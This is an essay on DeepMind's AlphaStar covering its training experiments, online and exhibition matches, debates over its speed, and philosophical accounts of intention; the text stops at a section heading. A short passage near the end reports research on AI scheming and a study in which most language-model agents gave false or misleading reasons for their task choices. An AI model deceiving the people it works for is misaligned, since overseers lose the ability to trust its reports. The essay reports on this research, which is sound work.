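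The experiment on opponents shows why a single rating can mislead. Agents that trained only against the current version had a rating of 1,519, nearly the best. But they forgot a good deal of what they had learned, and their lowest win rate against their own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents trained against the mixture of opponents.

In February 2019 Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, suspected that the first version relied on very fast control of its stalkers. If so, he suggested, tighter limits should force it to learn something new. The later experiment supports part of this idea. Agents with looser limits became weaker, and Vinyals and colleagues suggest this may be because they spent more of their training refining unit control and less learning varied strategies. But tighter limits didn't make agents stronger. Halving the allowance lowered their rating by only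 4 points, and cutting it to a tenth lowered it by almost 400. The ratings also don't show which strategies the agents used at each speed.

The exact numbers are specific to this map and match-up. Small differences deserve little weight because, although a rating from 11,000 games measures one trained agent precisely, a second agent trained the same way might be somewhat stronger or weaker. That variation is much too small to explain the larger gaps, such as the one between 149 and 1,540.

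None of these experiments can show why AlphaStar made a particular move. Suppose it sacrifices two oracles, which are Protoss aircraft, to disrupt the enemy's workers, as agents in DeepMind's first league learned to do. It may have copied the raid from people, or practised it because some z listed oracles. The raid may also have beaten an exploiter or be a good idea in that position, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

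Researchers could train another agent without z and see whether it still builds oracles. If it never did, they would know that z mattered for oracles in general, but not why the first agent sent these two at this moment. The second agent would also play differently from the opening onwards, so it might never reach the same position. An ablation compares two agents' average results over thousands of games, so it doesn't explain why one agent made a particular move in a particular situation.

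### The anonymous games online

DeepMind tested the final agents on Blizzard's European servers, against players who had agreed to face AlphaStar but didn't know when they were playing it. Blizzard's system chose the opponents. A filter limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. One of these actions, such as ordering a group to attack a point, can count as up to three in the game's measure of actions per minute. AlphaStar's average rate of effective actions was close to that of humans, and its peak rates were lower.

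The Protoss agent reached 6,275 MMR, the Terran agent 6,048 and the Zerg agent 5,835. All three ranked at Grandmaster level, and together they placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. The Protoss agent won 25 of its last 30 games, and the other two each won 18 of their last 30. DeepMind estimated the ratings with a formula in which the chance of a win is approximately Φ(d/568), where d is the difference in MMR and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Protoss agent should therefore beat a player with the Terran agent's rating about 66% of the time.

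These games did not show how AlphaStar would fare under repeated play, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. An anonymous opponent sees only one game, but a player who knew they were facing AlphaStar and could play it twenty times might find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

According to Huang and colleagues, the published replays show Grandmaster players easily beating AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds armed towers near the enemy base early in the game. They also show that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. DeepMind had included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies it used to test the league's robustness, but the agents may have played those strategies less skilfully than people online did, or just differently.

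### Later agents trained in similar ways

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimated that repeating AlphaStar's training would cost about $3.2 million in chip rental, before any tuning or testing. Three Chinese teams built similar systems with less computation, and the difficulties they had reveal more about how training shapes play.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) reimplemented AlphaStar's league at Tencent in *TStarBot-X*, for Zerg agents on one map. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, the zergling rush or the roach push. Han and colleagues attributed this to insufficient exploration, though someone watching the agent might have concluded that it was aggressive or that it had found the best strategy.

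They solved the problem partly by training some exploiters on human games that featured particular units, and partly by writing rules. One rule pushed the main agent, once it had seen an enemy air unit, towards constructing a building that could produce a counter. The designers therefore know where this response came from, though it can look as if the agent has worked out what the enemy is planning. The finished agent beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1, with every opponent playing Zerg.

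Wang and colleagues trained their Terran agent at the company inspir.ai, also on one map. In June 2020 it beat the professionals TIME and TooDming 2–0 each. When exploiters learned only from wins and losses, they had great difficulty discovering the reaper rush, a common early attack with fast Terran infantry. The team then rewarded exploiters for specialising in chosen human strategies, and the main agent learned to defend against this rush. They also started two main agents from the same imitated policy about 15 days apart, and the two developed different styles. An agent's style can depend on when it joined the league and which opponents it faced there, as well as on what works in StarCraft II.

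Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, focused on the weaknesses they saw in AlphaStar. When they reimplemented its exploiters, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They therefore gave some exploiters a z that had worked well for the main agent, and others a z that the main agent had rarely managed to carry out. They also trained a network to predict what the opponent was hiding, and every 30 seconds they rewarded the agent if the prediction had improved.

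This reward led to more scouting. A viewer who thinks this agent scouts to learn about the enemy is close to describing what its designers rewarded. AlphaStar had no such reward, so its scouting may only be a copied habit.

This team also tested its agent in repeated games against the same players, which DeepMind had not done. The agent beat the professional herO 3–2, drew 10–10 with two others and beat a fourth 12–8. It won 35 of the 65 games, all Protoss against Protoss, so it remained competitive against people who had time to study it.

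By 2026 many researchers had turned to language models. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes AlphaStar's approach as prohibitively expensive and poor at generalising, and discusses an interface that lets language models choose the strategy without controlling individual units. Researchers still apply reinforcement learning to smaller parts of the game. For example, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) deals with controlling units in battle.

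The programs that coding agents write have improved quickly. In Huang and Xiao's tests, programs written by Anthropic's Fable 5 won no games against the strongest cheating opponent, while those written by GPT-6 Astra often beat it. One of Astra's programs went on to win 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. In 2020, Wang and colleagues' agent had already won at least 96% of its games against the same cheating opponent, though on different maps. That agent took 58 days to train, whereas a coding agent needs hours. Huang and Xiao tested the programs only against built-in opponents, so the programs have no rating to compare with AlphaStar's 6,275.

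## What players and commentators inferred from the public matches

In December 2018 DeepMind tested the first version of AlphaStar against two professionals and kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. Players, commentators and programmers then argued about why the agent had won. They could study the replays, and two of them had played the games. But several explanations usually fitted the same game, and they couldn't test these by repeating the game with one condition changed.

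### Ten games against ten agents

All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. On 12 December AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg, and according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*, he put himself in the top 1% of Protoss players but wouldn't say he was at professional level. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

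Each game was against a different agent, but TLO thought he was facing the same one throughout, so what he learned in one game could mislead him in the next. The scores are also weak evidence about any single agent, because each played only once. Agents that beat MaNa only 55% of the time would still win five games in a row about once in twenty attempts.

MaNa later described how he had misread the agents. He saw many gateways, the buildings that produce basic Protoss soldiers, and almost no advanced technology. A human who builds like this is usually about to attack with everything, so MaNa expected the agents to do the same, defended too heavily and neglected his economy. But the agents never fully committed to an attack, and always had an economy that let them continue the game.

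In a forum thread, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), one viewer repeated MaNa's remark that the agents played without fear. In one game, AlphaStar's stalkers walked up the narrow ramp into MaNa's base. Human players avoid this because a sentry, a Protoss support unit, can block the ramp with a force field and split the attacking army. The viewer argued that AlphaStar knew either that MaNa had no sentry or that it would win the fight anyway.

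Another poster replied that nobody had shown AlphaStar could predict its battles so well. This poster argued that, at best, AlphaStar had expected to have the upper hand against an opponent who controlled units as well as it did, and MaNa couldn't match that control. The poster suggested checking AlphaStar's training games to see how reliably it judged its fights, which would test the claim about prediction but not the one about fear. A third poster thought the agents didn't understand force fields at all, and TLO also found them weak against force fields. If the agents didn't understand force fields, they may have looked brave because they didn't recognize the danger.

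Some viewers also saw deception. In notes kept during the broadcast, gwern, a writer on AI, called the fifth game against MaNa "especially bizarre". The agent placed a pylon, a small building that powers others, in MaNa's base and built military structures nearby. One viewer considered the pylon a deliberate distraction, but admitted that it could be random noise. When another viewer asked whether AlphaStar ever bluffed, Vinyals answered that agents sometimes started a building and cancelled it once the opponent had seen it, but that it would be hard to know why. Cancelling refunds most of the resources spent on a building, so an agent could learn to do it just to recover them before an attack.

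### The game MaNa won

The broadcast ended with a live game between MaNa and a new AlphaStar agent, which had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. DeepMind had trained it for only seven days. MaNa loaded immortals, heavy walkers that are strong against stalkers, into a flying transport called a warp prism and raided the agent's base. Each time the transport appeared, the agent brought its whole army home, then sent it out again when the transport flew out of sight. The agent also kept building oracles, which can't shoot at aircraft, even though a single phoenix, a Protoss fighter, could have attacked the transport. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army, then attacked and won.

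Many viewers thought the agent was confused. One pointed out that it reacted whenever the transport came into view, and concluded that it lacked understanding rather than vision. This is a fair objection to blaming the camera alone, but calling the agent confused mostly restates what the army did and doesn't explain why the agent didn't leave a few stalkers at home.

Korzekwa considered three possible causes, including the camera and too little training. This agent seemed worse than its predecessors at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army, perhaps because it couldn't see both places at once. It had also trained for only about as long as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their internal games at DeepMind against the agents that beat MaNa.

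The third possibility was that all the agents had the same weakness and MaNa only discovered it in his sixth game. Korzekwa thought the first two causes more likely but couldn't rule out the third. TLO's comments give the third some support. He said the agents he had seen often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid. All but one of those agents could see the whole map. But he said this after the live game, which may have influenced his impression.

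MaNa didn't believe the raids had won him the game, according to the forum thread. Elsewhere he criticised the agents for persistently relying on basic units, which he said finally failed them in this match. The raids could still have contributed, because they may have mattered mainly by giving him time to build an army that basic units couldn't beat.

David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, said it was hard to know why the agent won or lost any individual game. He wouldn't choose between the camera, the shorter training and the different training opponents as explanations. To separate these causes, DeepMind could have tested several agents in the same position against the same raids. If an agent with seven days of training and a view of the whole map also marched back and forth, the camera wouldn't be the main problem. If a camera agent with more training defended without marching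 back and forth, lack of training would be the better explanation.

### Whether AlphaStar won through speed

In its announcement, DeepMind credited AlphaStar's wins to better decisions in overall strategy and in battle, not to faster clicking or reactions. It said AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it saw. PC Gamer repeated the conclusion that AlphaStar hadn't won through extraordinary speed.

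An average over a whole game can hide the few seconds that decide it. An agent that averages 280 APM for ten minutes makes 2,800 actions. If it fights six five-second battles at 600 APM, only 300 of those actions happen in battle. The other 2,500 are spread over nine and a half minutes, at about 263 APM. The battles raise the average by only about 17 APM, even though the agent acts more than twice as fast during them.

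DeepMind also limited AlphaStar's APM over short periods. Irpan reported the limits as 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over fifteen seconds and 300 over a minute. But 600 APM over five seconds allows 50 actions, and the agent could take most of them in a single second. Viewers saw the game's counter reach 900 and even 1,500 APM, partly because it counts some actions more than once.

The fourth game against MaNa drew the most criticism. AlphaStar built large numbers of stalkers, although MaNa had immortals, which normally beat them. The agent attacked from three sides at once and used the stalkers' "blink", a short-range teleport, to pull damaged ones out of danger. Building the stalkers looked like a strategic mistake by human standards, but it worked because AlphaStar controlled them so well. So it's hard to say whether the agent won through strategy or speed.

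Irpan thought people were angry mainly because DeepMind had said AlphaStar played within human limits. Viewers took this as a promise of a fair fight, and then saw unit control that no human could match. He still defended the agent's decisions, pointing out that older programs took thousands of actions per minute and fell far short of professional level. Speed alone clearly wasn't enough, but AlphaStar may have needed it to win.

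Five days after the broadcast, DeepMind updated its announcement to explain that TLO's actions per minute were high because he used rapid-fire keys and certain key bindings. DeepMind also noted that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

#### Korzekwa's measurements

Korzekwa compared AlphaStar's speed in battle with that of human professionals. He asked StarCraft fans on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays of their games. Some files were too old to open and others repeated players or maps, so he analysed 15. He measured APM over five-second periods and picked about ten peaks per game. He then watched each peak to see whether the player was mainly fighting. He did the same for AlphaStar's five wins against MaNa.

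The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. In combat, their peaks were usually between 200 and 350. A few peaks were higher, but those tended to include repeated clicks or orders to produce units. Korzekwa wasn't confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat commands alone. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215 APM.

AlphaStar's peak in combat was 495 APM in the second game and higher in its other wins. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of fighting, and six in which it stayed above 500 for longer than that, all without wasted or inaccurate clicks. MaNa had the higher peak in the second game, at 615 APM, but he reached it early on by idly switching between selections. AlphaStar reached its peak while it was picking out vulnerable enemies, lifting others off the ground and keeping its own army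 together.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won. He listed several weaknesses in his method. Reddit users may have suggested an unrepresentative set of players. He isn't an expert at the game, and he alone decided what counted as combat. His software sometimes placed events a few seconds too early or too late, which matters when each period lasts only five seconds, a length he chose somewhat arbitrarily. It also left out some actions, such as camera movements.

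These problems make the exact figures uncertain, though they probably don't explain the whole gap. A bigger problem is that Korzekwa measured how fast AlphaStar played when it won, not how fast it needed to play to win. At 350 APM, it might still have beaten MaNa or it might have lost every game, and only games played at a lower limit could show which.

Korzekwa also wrote that the agent "seems to reserve" many of its actions for critical moments. It may have learned to do this, since DeepMind discarded any actions above its limits. But more units need orders during battles, so an agent that only responded to the current situation would also act faster then, without having saved any actions.

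#### The camera and other advantages

The first ten agents saw everything within range of their own units and buildings, wherever it was on the map. DeepMind argued that the agents still had to divide their attention, because they switched between places about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. But an agent may switch as often as a human and still know more about the places it isn't dealing with. The agents also didn't have to use actions to look around the map, as people do.

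An agent can seem unusually alert because it receives the positions of hidden units as data. In one game MaNa built dark templar, soldiers that are invisible except for a faint shimmer. Irpan noticed that AlphaStar began building observers, which reveal invisible units, as soon as the templar came within range. A human would have had to be looking at the right part of the map and notice the shimmer. AlphaStar's quick response is therefore weak evidence that it had anticipated the attack.

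DeepMind supported its claim about better decisions by training two more agents, one with the camera and one without. The camera agent became almost as strong, with both rated above 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal scale. But this experiment didn't test the effect of speed, and an internal rating doesn't show how an agent will do against people. MaNa beat an early camera agent in their only game.

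The professional player TLO praised agents that took well-known strategies and turned them "on their head". MaNa, the other professional, thought his games had involved few crucial decisions and credited AlphaStar's wins to its control of units.

For the online games later in 2019, DeepMind cut AlphaStar's limit from 50 actions in five seconds to 22, and counted camera movements towards it. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO called the earlier style "a little bit degenerate", because AlphaStar often built mainly one unit and won with a single perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies soon after the new limit came in. This suggests that speed had shaped the agents' strategy as well as their fighting, although the training of the agents he compared also differed in other ways.

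### Recognising AlphaStar online

In July 2019 Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* announced that several experimental versions of AlphaStar would play a small number of online games anonymously, and that Blizzard wouldn't reveal when. Players who had agreed to take part soon began looking for the agent and sharing replays of opponents they suspected were AlphaStar.

Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the top 2% of players, noticed near the end of a game that his opponent was lifting its buildings off the ground when it had clearly lost, and dropping workers into his base to fight. These choices were odd, but a person could have made them too. He didn't find out until he watched the replay that his opponent had used no control groups, which are sets of units that a player assigns to a key to select them quickly. Korzekwa knew of nobody who played at a high level without them.

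Lowko couldn't have seen this during the game, because players never see how an opponent selects units. The replay shows selections and camera movements, and viewers can pause or rewind it. Players could also compare several games and look for the same habits.

Other suspected AlphaStar replays showed the same lack of control groups, along with mistakes that skilled people rarely make. The agent trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous passage to reach one enemy unit, and stuck to tactics that were failing. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players also noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. All three belonged to AlphaStar. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly, among other measures, to keep the agent anonymous.

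These clues differ greatly in strength, and one that is very rare among human players can be stronger evidence than a strange move. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AlphaStar plays in one of every 1,000 games, and that a strange building appears in 90% of its games and 1% of human games. In 100,000 games, 90 of AlphaStar's and 999 of the humans' would contain one, so a player who saw a strange building would be facing AlphaStar only about 8% of the time. Now suppose AlphaStar never uses control groups and only one human game in 10,000 lacks them. About 110 games would then lack control groups, and AlphaStar would have played 100 of them, or about 91%.

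Nobody reported how many human opponents players mistook for AlphaStar, so the accuracy of their identifications is unknown. The *Map* page for Kairos Junction on Spawning Tool, a site where players share replays, lists a five-minute game from July 2019 whose winner a user called the "real Alphastar". The winner's name was a row of capital I's and small L's, which look alike. Human players also use such names to stay anonymous, and the user gave no other evidence. Players who already suspected an opponent were more likely to search the replay for oddities, and most people would find some in any long game.

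Recognising AlphaStar didn't explain its moves either. It didn't need control groups because it could select units directly from a list, so viewers could tell from their absence how it gave commands, but nothing about its strategy. It may have played on in lost positions because it had no way to concede. Vinyals said in January 2019 that DeepMind hadn't given it one, and if that was still true in July, it had to keep playing. Its failure to change tactics is more informative about how it played, though a viewer can't tell from one game whether it missed the problem or had never learned an alternative.

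### What the professionals said

The professionals' descriptions of AlphaStar are hard to reconcile. Most come from DeepMind's announcements in January and October 2019, and one comes from a message by TLO that Fortune (2019) reproduced.

| Player | Agents he was describing | His words |
|---|---|---|
| MaNa | The five he played in December 2018 | "a very human style of gameplay" |
| TLO | The first version, in January 2019 | "plays completely different than a human" |
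| Kelazhur | The later version, in October 2019 | "unimaginably unusual" |
| TLO | The later version, in October 2019 | "doesn't feel superhuman" |

Some of the disagreement may be only apparent, because the players were describing different aspects of AlphaStar's play. An agent that learned from human games can use familiar openings and manoeuvres and still choose armies or take risks that no professional would. TLO's remark in October was about how precisely AlphaStar controlled its units, while the professional player Kelazhur (Diego Schwimer) was talking about strategy. MaNa had changed his emphasis by then, and said the agent had developed strategies differently from human players.

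The players were also describing different agents. MaNa was impressed that AlphaStar used different strategies in almost every game, which would suggest flexibility in a human opponent. But he had faced five agents, and each could have played the same way every time. One agent in the first league built many disruptors, Protoss units that fire a slow explosive ball. Vinyals explained that such an agent had received a reward of 2 for a win with at least one disruptor and 1 for any other win. Someone who mistook the agents for one player might have thought it had chosen disruptors to surprise its opponent.

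TLO made his January comment to defend MaNa against people who said MaNa had played badly, so TLO had reason to stress how strange the opponent was. By October he had helped DeepMind choose the speed limits, and he is a co-author of the 2019 paper by Vinyals and colleagues. DeepMind also thanked MaNa and Kelazhur for their advice. None of this makes the players' descriptions false, and TLO spoke openly about AlphaStar's mistakes, such as blowing up its own units. But DeepMind chose which comments to include in its announcements, so they aren't a survey of professional opinion.

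Professionals know better than almost anyone which moves are unusual and which are dangerous. Their explanations of those moves are less reliable, especially when they already know the result. A charge up a ramp looks confident or reckless depending on whether it wins, although the agent may have had the same reason, or none, in both cases. They could test their explanations by writing down what they expect an agent to do next before they watch it, and checking how often they are right.

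DeepMind's researchers could add what they knew about the training, but that didn't always establish why AlphaStar played as it did. TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun's reporter a game in which AlphaStar closed a gap in its wall of buildings with a single unit. The reporter asked whether this came from the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. Vinyals said it came from reinforcement learning in general but especially from the exploiters, since they would probably have slipped through any gap. His account is plausible, but AlphaStar began by copying human players, who close gaps in the same way, so it may have learned this from them.

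## What it means to say that a game-playing program intends something

In its matches against TLO and MaNa, AlphaStar often put more workers on its minerals than professionals consider worthwhile. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* listed this among AlphaStar's questionable choices. Viewers disagreed about the purpose of the extra workers, and some doubted there was one. This is partly because people mean different things when they say that a program intends something, and each meaning requires different evidence.

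### What the extra workers might have been for

A Protoss base normally has eight mineral clusters, and the game displays a target of 16 workers for them, or two per cluster. A third worker at each cluster still adds a little income. AlphaStar's surplus was sometimes small. One viewer who reviewed the fourth game against MaNa counted 17 mineral workers at one base and 19 at another.

DeepMind said that later agents in its league overfilled their bases with workers to strengthen the economy, one of the strategies that replaced the risky rushes favoured by earlier agents. A poster in *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24* (2019) suggested that the additional workers were insurance instead. If an agent's stalkers win nearly every battle, its opponents' best hope is to raid its workers, so it may do well to keep extra ones. The poster offered this only as an example and didn't know whether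 it was true.

The agents may also have copied the habit of overfilling mineral lines. A player in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* had recommended it long before AlphaStar did it, so the human replays used in training could have included examples. Tizzy, a reader commenting on *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, thought that agents that learn by playing one another may keep odd behaviours "for no particular purpose". Another reader, decius, replied that every weird move had the goal of victory.

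These explanations overlap. The habit of building spare workers may have spread through the league because it reduced the damage from attacks such as the oracle raids, even if no agent's network represented a raid when the agent ordered a worker.

A calculation shows why the economics can't settle the matter. A poster in *LotV economy worker pairing* put the income of a full base at about 816 minerals a minute, with each of the last workers adding about 18. These figures may not match the version of the game AlphaStar played, so the calculation is only illustrative. If all eight workers beyond the first 16 add 18 each, the first 16 bring in 672 a minute, or 42 each.

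Suppose an agent with 16 workers builds six more for 300 minerals. The extra workers bring in 108 minerals a minute, so they pay for themselves in just under three minutes. If a raid then kills six workers, the agent still has 16, earning 672 a minute. An agent that had only 16 before the same raid has ten left, earning 420. The extra workers are then worth 252 a minute until the second agent replaces its losses. So the same purchase makes sense as an investment and as insurance, at least in a game that lasts long enough.

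### Goals that predict behaviour

On Dennett's account, whether an agent intends something may not depend on what happens inside it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can use physics, assume that the system works as its designers meant it to, or treat it as an agent that does what is sensible given its beliefs and goals. The third way often takes far less work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a chess program, whose next move is easier to predict by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by following its calculations.

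Freire and colleagues treat the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about the system's real nature. Dennett went further in *Real Patterns* (1991), arguing that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing them, even if the description contains some errors. On this view, if ascribing a goal to a system gives reliable predictions that a simpler description misses, the system has that goal in the only sense that matters. People ascribe goals to one another on the same basis, without looking at anyone's brain.

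Dennett gave an example of a goal that appears nowhere in a program's code. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he reported that a chess programmer had criticised a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But no line of the program contained this instruction, and the tendency came from many rules working together.

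On this account, the claim that AlphaStar builds extra workers because it wants protection against raids has to predict more than the simple rule that it builds about 19 mineral workers per base. For example, the claim might predict that the agent will build more spares after it sees an oracle. If the number stays the same whatever the enemy does, the simple rule predicts just as well without mentioning a goal.

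Critics can object that an agent might produce the same play by forecasting or by following a fixed table of responses, as with the agent that lifted its buildings. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might sometimes work equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. That is hard to accept for anyone who needs to know how the agent will behave in an unfamiliar position, where the forecast and the table could lead to different moves. Dennett could answer that the two interpretations then lead to different predictions, which observers should test.

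### Intentions as plans inside the agent

Other philosophers say that intention requires an internal state that guides the action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a commitment and not just a strong desire. Someone who intends to fly to Paris on Friday stops debating whether to go, works out how to reach the airport, and turns down invitations for that evening. The intention saves the person from reconsidering everything at each moment and makes them predictable to others.

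Bratman used an imagined pair of video games to show that people can aim at something without intending it. An ambidextrous player plays both games at once and tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. Trying for both targets is sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one. But planning to hit both would be irrational, and the player has no more reason to plan on one than on the other. Bratman concluded that the player aims at both targets but does not intend to hit either.

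An agent could steer towards a larger income without a plan to get one. To show a plan in Bratman's sense, researchers would need to find something in the network that represented the future workforce, persisted from step to step, and kept the agent from making competing purchases. Persistent behaviour would be weak evidence of a plan, because habits also persist.

Some programs are designed to store their intentions explicitly. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) described software that stores its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has committed to, which they called intentions. A programmer can read these plans directly. AlphaStar's memory holds only unlabelled numbers, so researchers looking for its plans must first work out what those numbers represent.

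*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) uses a "ladder" based on the same ideas, running from the designer's intentions down to the executed action. Each level causes the one below it, so the question of why an agent acted can have several correct answers. For example, AlphaStar ordered its 49th worker because its policy gave that order a high probability, and it had that policy because of training that DeepMind designed to produce wins. None of these answers establishes that the agent wanted a 49th worker.

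Montese also discusses a way of measuring intention from behaviour alone. Observers first propose a desire, such as having 22 workers on minerals. The agent's intention is then the probability that it will reach that state from its present one, added up over all the paths that lead there. Each step on a path has the probability

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

where *a* is the action, *s* the present state and *s′* the next one. The first factor comes from the agent's choices, and the second from how the game responds.

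Montese points out that the resulting number combines how much an agent wants something with how able it is to get it. Suppose one agent orders the last worker it needs in half of its games, and 80% of those orders succeed. Another agent orders it in 80% of its games, but only half of those orders succeed, perhaps because raiders keep killing the worker. Both get an intention of 0.4. Montese proposes comparing each number with the highest value the agent could have reached by choosing every action for that purpose. The first agent achieved half of its possible 0.8, while the second achieved 80% of its possible 0.5, which suggests that the second has a stronger preference.

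### Whether the agent would have acted differently

Another group of definitions depends on what the agent would do if its action no longer affected the result. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start with an agent that has beliefs and assigns a value to each outcome. Roughly, the agent intends to affect a result by an action if some other action would be at least as good once the result was fixed at what the original action would have produced.

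Suppose AlphaStar would receive the additional 108 minerals a minute whether or not it built the six extra workers. If building something else then became at least as good, AlphaStar was building the workers for the income. The definition also separates intended results from side effects. Extra workers crowd the mineral line and give raiders an easier target. If the line would be just as crowded without them, the workers would be no less worth building, so the agent doesn't intend the crowding, even if it can predict it.

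Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and used it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour. A major advantage is that researchers can run an experiment instead of arguing about hidden states. But the original definition takes the agent's beliefs and values as given, and these are what people disagree about when the agent is a neural network.

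Experimenters also have to decide whether they are testing the trained network alone or the network together with its training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. AlphaStar's parameters were frozen when it played MaNa. If Blizzard had changed the game so that a third worker on a cluster gathered nothing, the frozen agent might have kept building extra workers indefinitely. Another round of training would probably have removed the habit. In that case, the network together with its training would meet the definition, but the network alone would not, at least for this behaviour. It would be fair to say that the training selected extra workers for their income, but misleading to say that the agent MaNa faced was trying to get that income.

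### How people explain one another's actions

Viewers usually explain an agent's play as they would a person's, without applying any of these definitions. Freire and colleagues mention a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, whose participants watched triangles and other simple shapes move around and described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. An army that retreats from a ramp can look frightened too.

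The psychologist Bertram Malle described how people explain behaviour in everyday life in *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004). People explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping, simply by giving its causes. They explain intentional behaviour mostly by giving reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on, though they may also describe the background to those reasons or what made the action possible.

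Suppose a human player builds six extra workers. "She expected a raid" and "she wanted to keep mining after it" give her reasons. "She lost three games to oracles last week" gives the background that led her to expect a raid. "She had minerals to spare" explains how she could do it. Malle's distinction matters because the background can be true of an agent that has no reasons. "It trained against opponents that raid workers" may correctly explain how AlphaStar acquired the habit of building extra workers, but a listener used to hearing about people will easily assume that AlphaStar expected a raid.

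MaNa also built workers constantly in the live game he won. He said afterwards that he had tried this in a few games, though not yet against very good Protoss players, and hoped it would be the first thing he had learned from AlphaStar. His explanation could be incomplete, but nobody could have found that reason in the replay. When a viewer asked whether AlphaStar followed some rule in deciding to build a 49th worker, Vinyals could only say that it was very hard to know.

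De Graaf and Malle (2017) argued in *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* that designers should build machines that explain their actions in terms of reasons, since people will expect this. Such explanations are certainly easier to follow than a list of network activations, but their accuracy depends on the machine having states that function roughly like beliefs and desires. Designers can't create those states by choosing familiar words for the explanations.

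### The dispute over mental words

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to describing AI systems in mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. They compare research into AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers treated such episodes as evidence of language without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

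The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting him. Nim may have just produced signs until he got food or a tickle. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that researchers should state the boring explanation in advance and design controls that could confirm it. They want better methods because they take seriously the danger that AI systems might scheme.

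Their criticism applies to much of the discussion of AlphaStar. One poster in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* also thought a pylon in an enemy base was a decoy, and that the extra workers showed AlphaStar knew better than human players, who stop at two per cluster only because the game displays 16 as the target. Someone replied that this gave AlphaStar "too much credit". Neither had counted how often agents built pylons where they distracted nobody, the comparison Terrace would have wanted.

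Freire and colleagues add that describing a system in intentional terms isn't itself evidence that the system has intentions, and that such a claim needs separate support. This is correct, but defenders of the vocabulary can accept it and still argue that mental words often lead to good predictions, sometimes ones that nobody would have thought of without them.

Grumbels, a poster in *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24*, argued that agents lack confidence in their own stalkers because they train against opponents who control units equally well. The poster predicted that an agent facing a human with many stalkers would overestimate them and avoid fights it could win. Other viewers thought the agents were fearless, which leads to the opposite prediction, so a few dozen games could show which description is better. Without the word "confidence", Grumbels's claim is that a policy that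 learned to retreat from evenly matched opponents will also retreat from weaker ones with the same army. This description is clumsier, but it includes the cause of the behaviour and doesn't suggest that the agent would become braver after a few wins.

Researchers can sometimes leave intention out of their measurements. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had language-model agents assign tasks in a simulated company, where two employees privately refused to work with a colleague. Of 135 agents that acted on this preference, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for their task choices. Taraz and colleagues counted a statement as a false claim if the agent's own information contradicted it and the agent used it to get the result it wanted or to avoid a question. They made no claim about intent, partly because a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how it reached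 its answer.

Even this definition keeps a modest idea of a goal, since it requires the agent to act systematically towards a result. Researchers studying StarCraft could similarly record "more than 16 mineral workers at a base" and leave the interpretation of these workers as "insurance" for the discussion, so that people who disagree about the agent's mind could still agree on the data.

### Many rewards fit the same play

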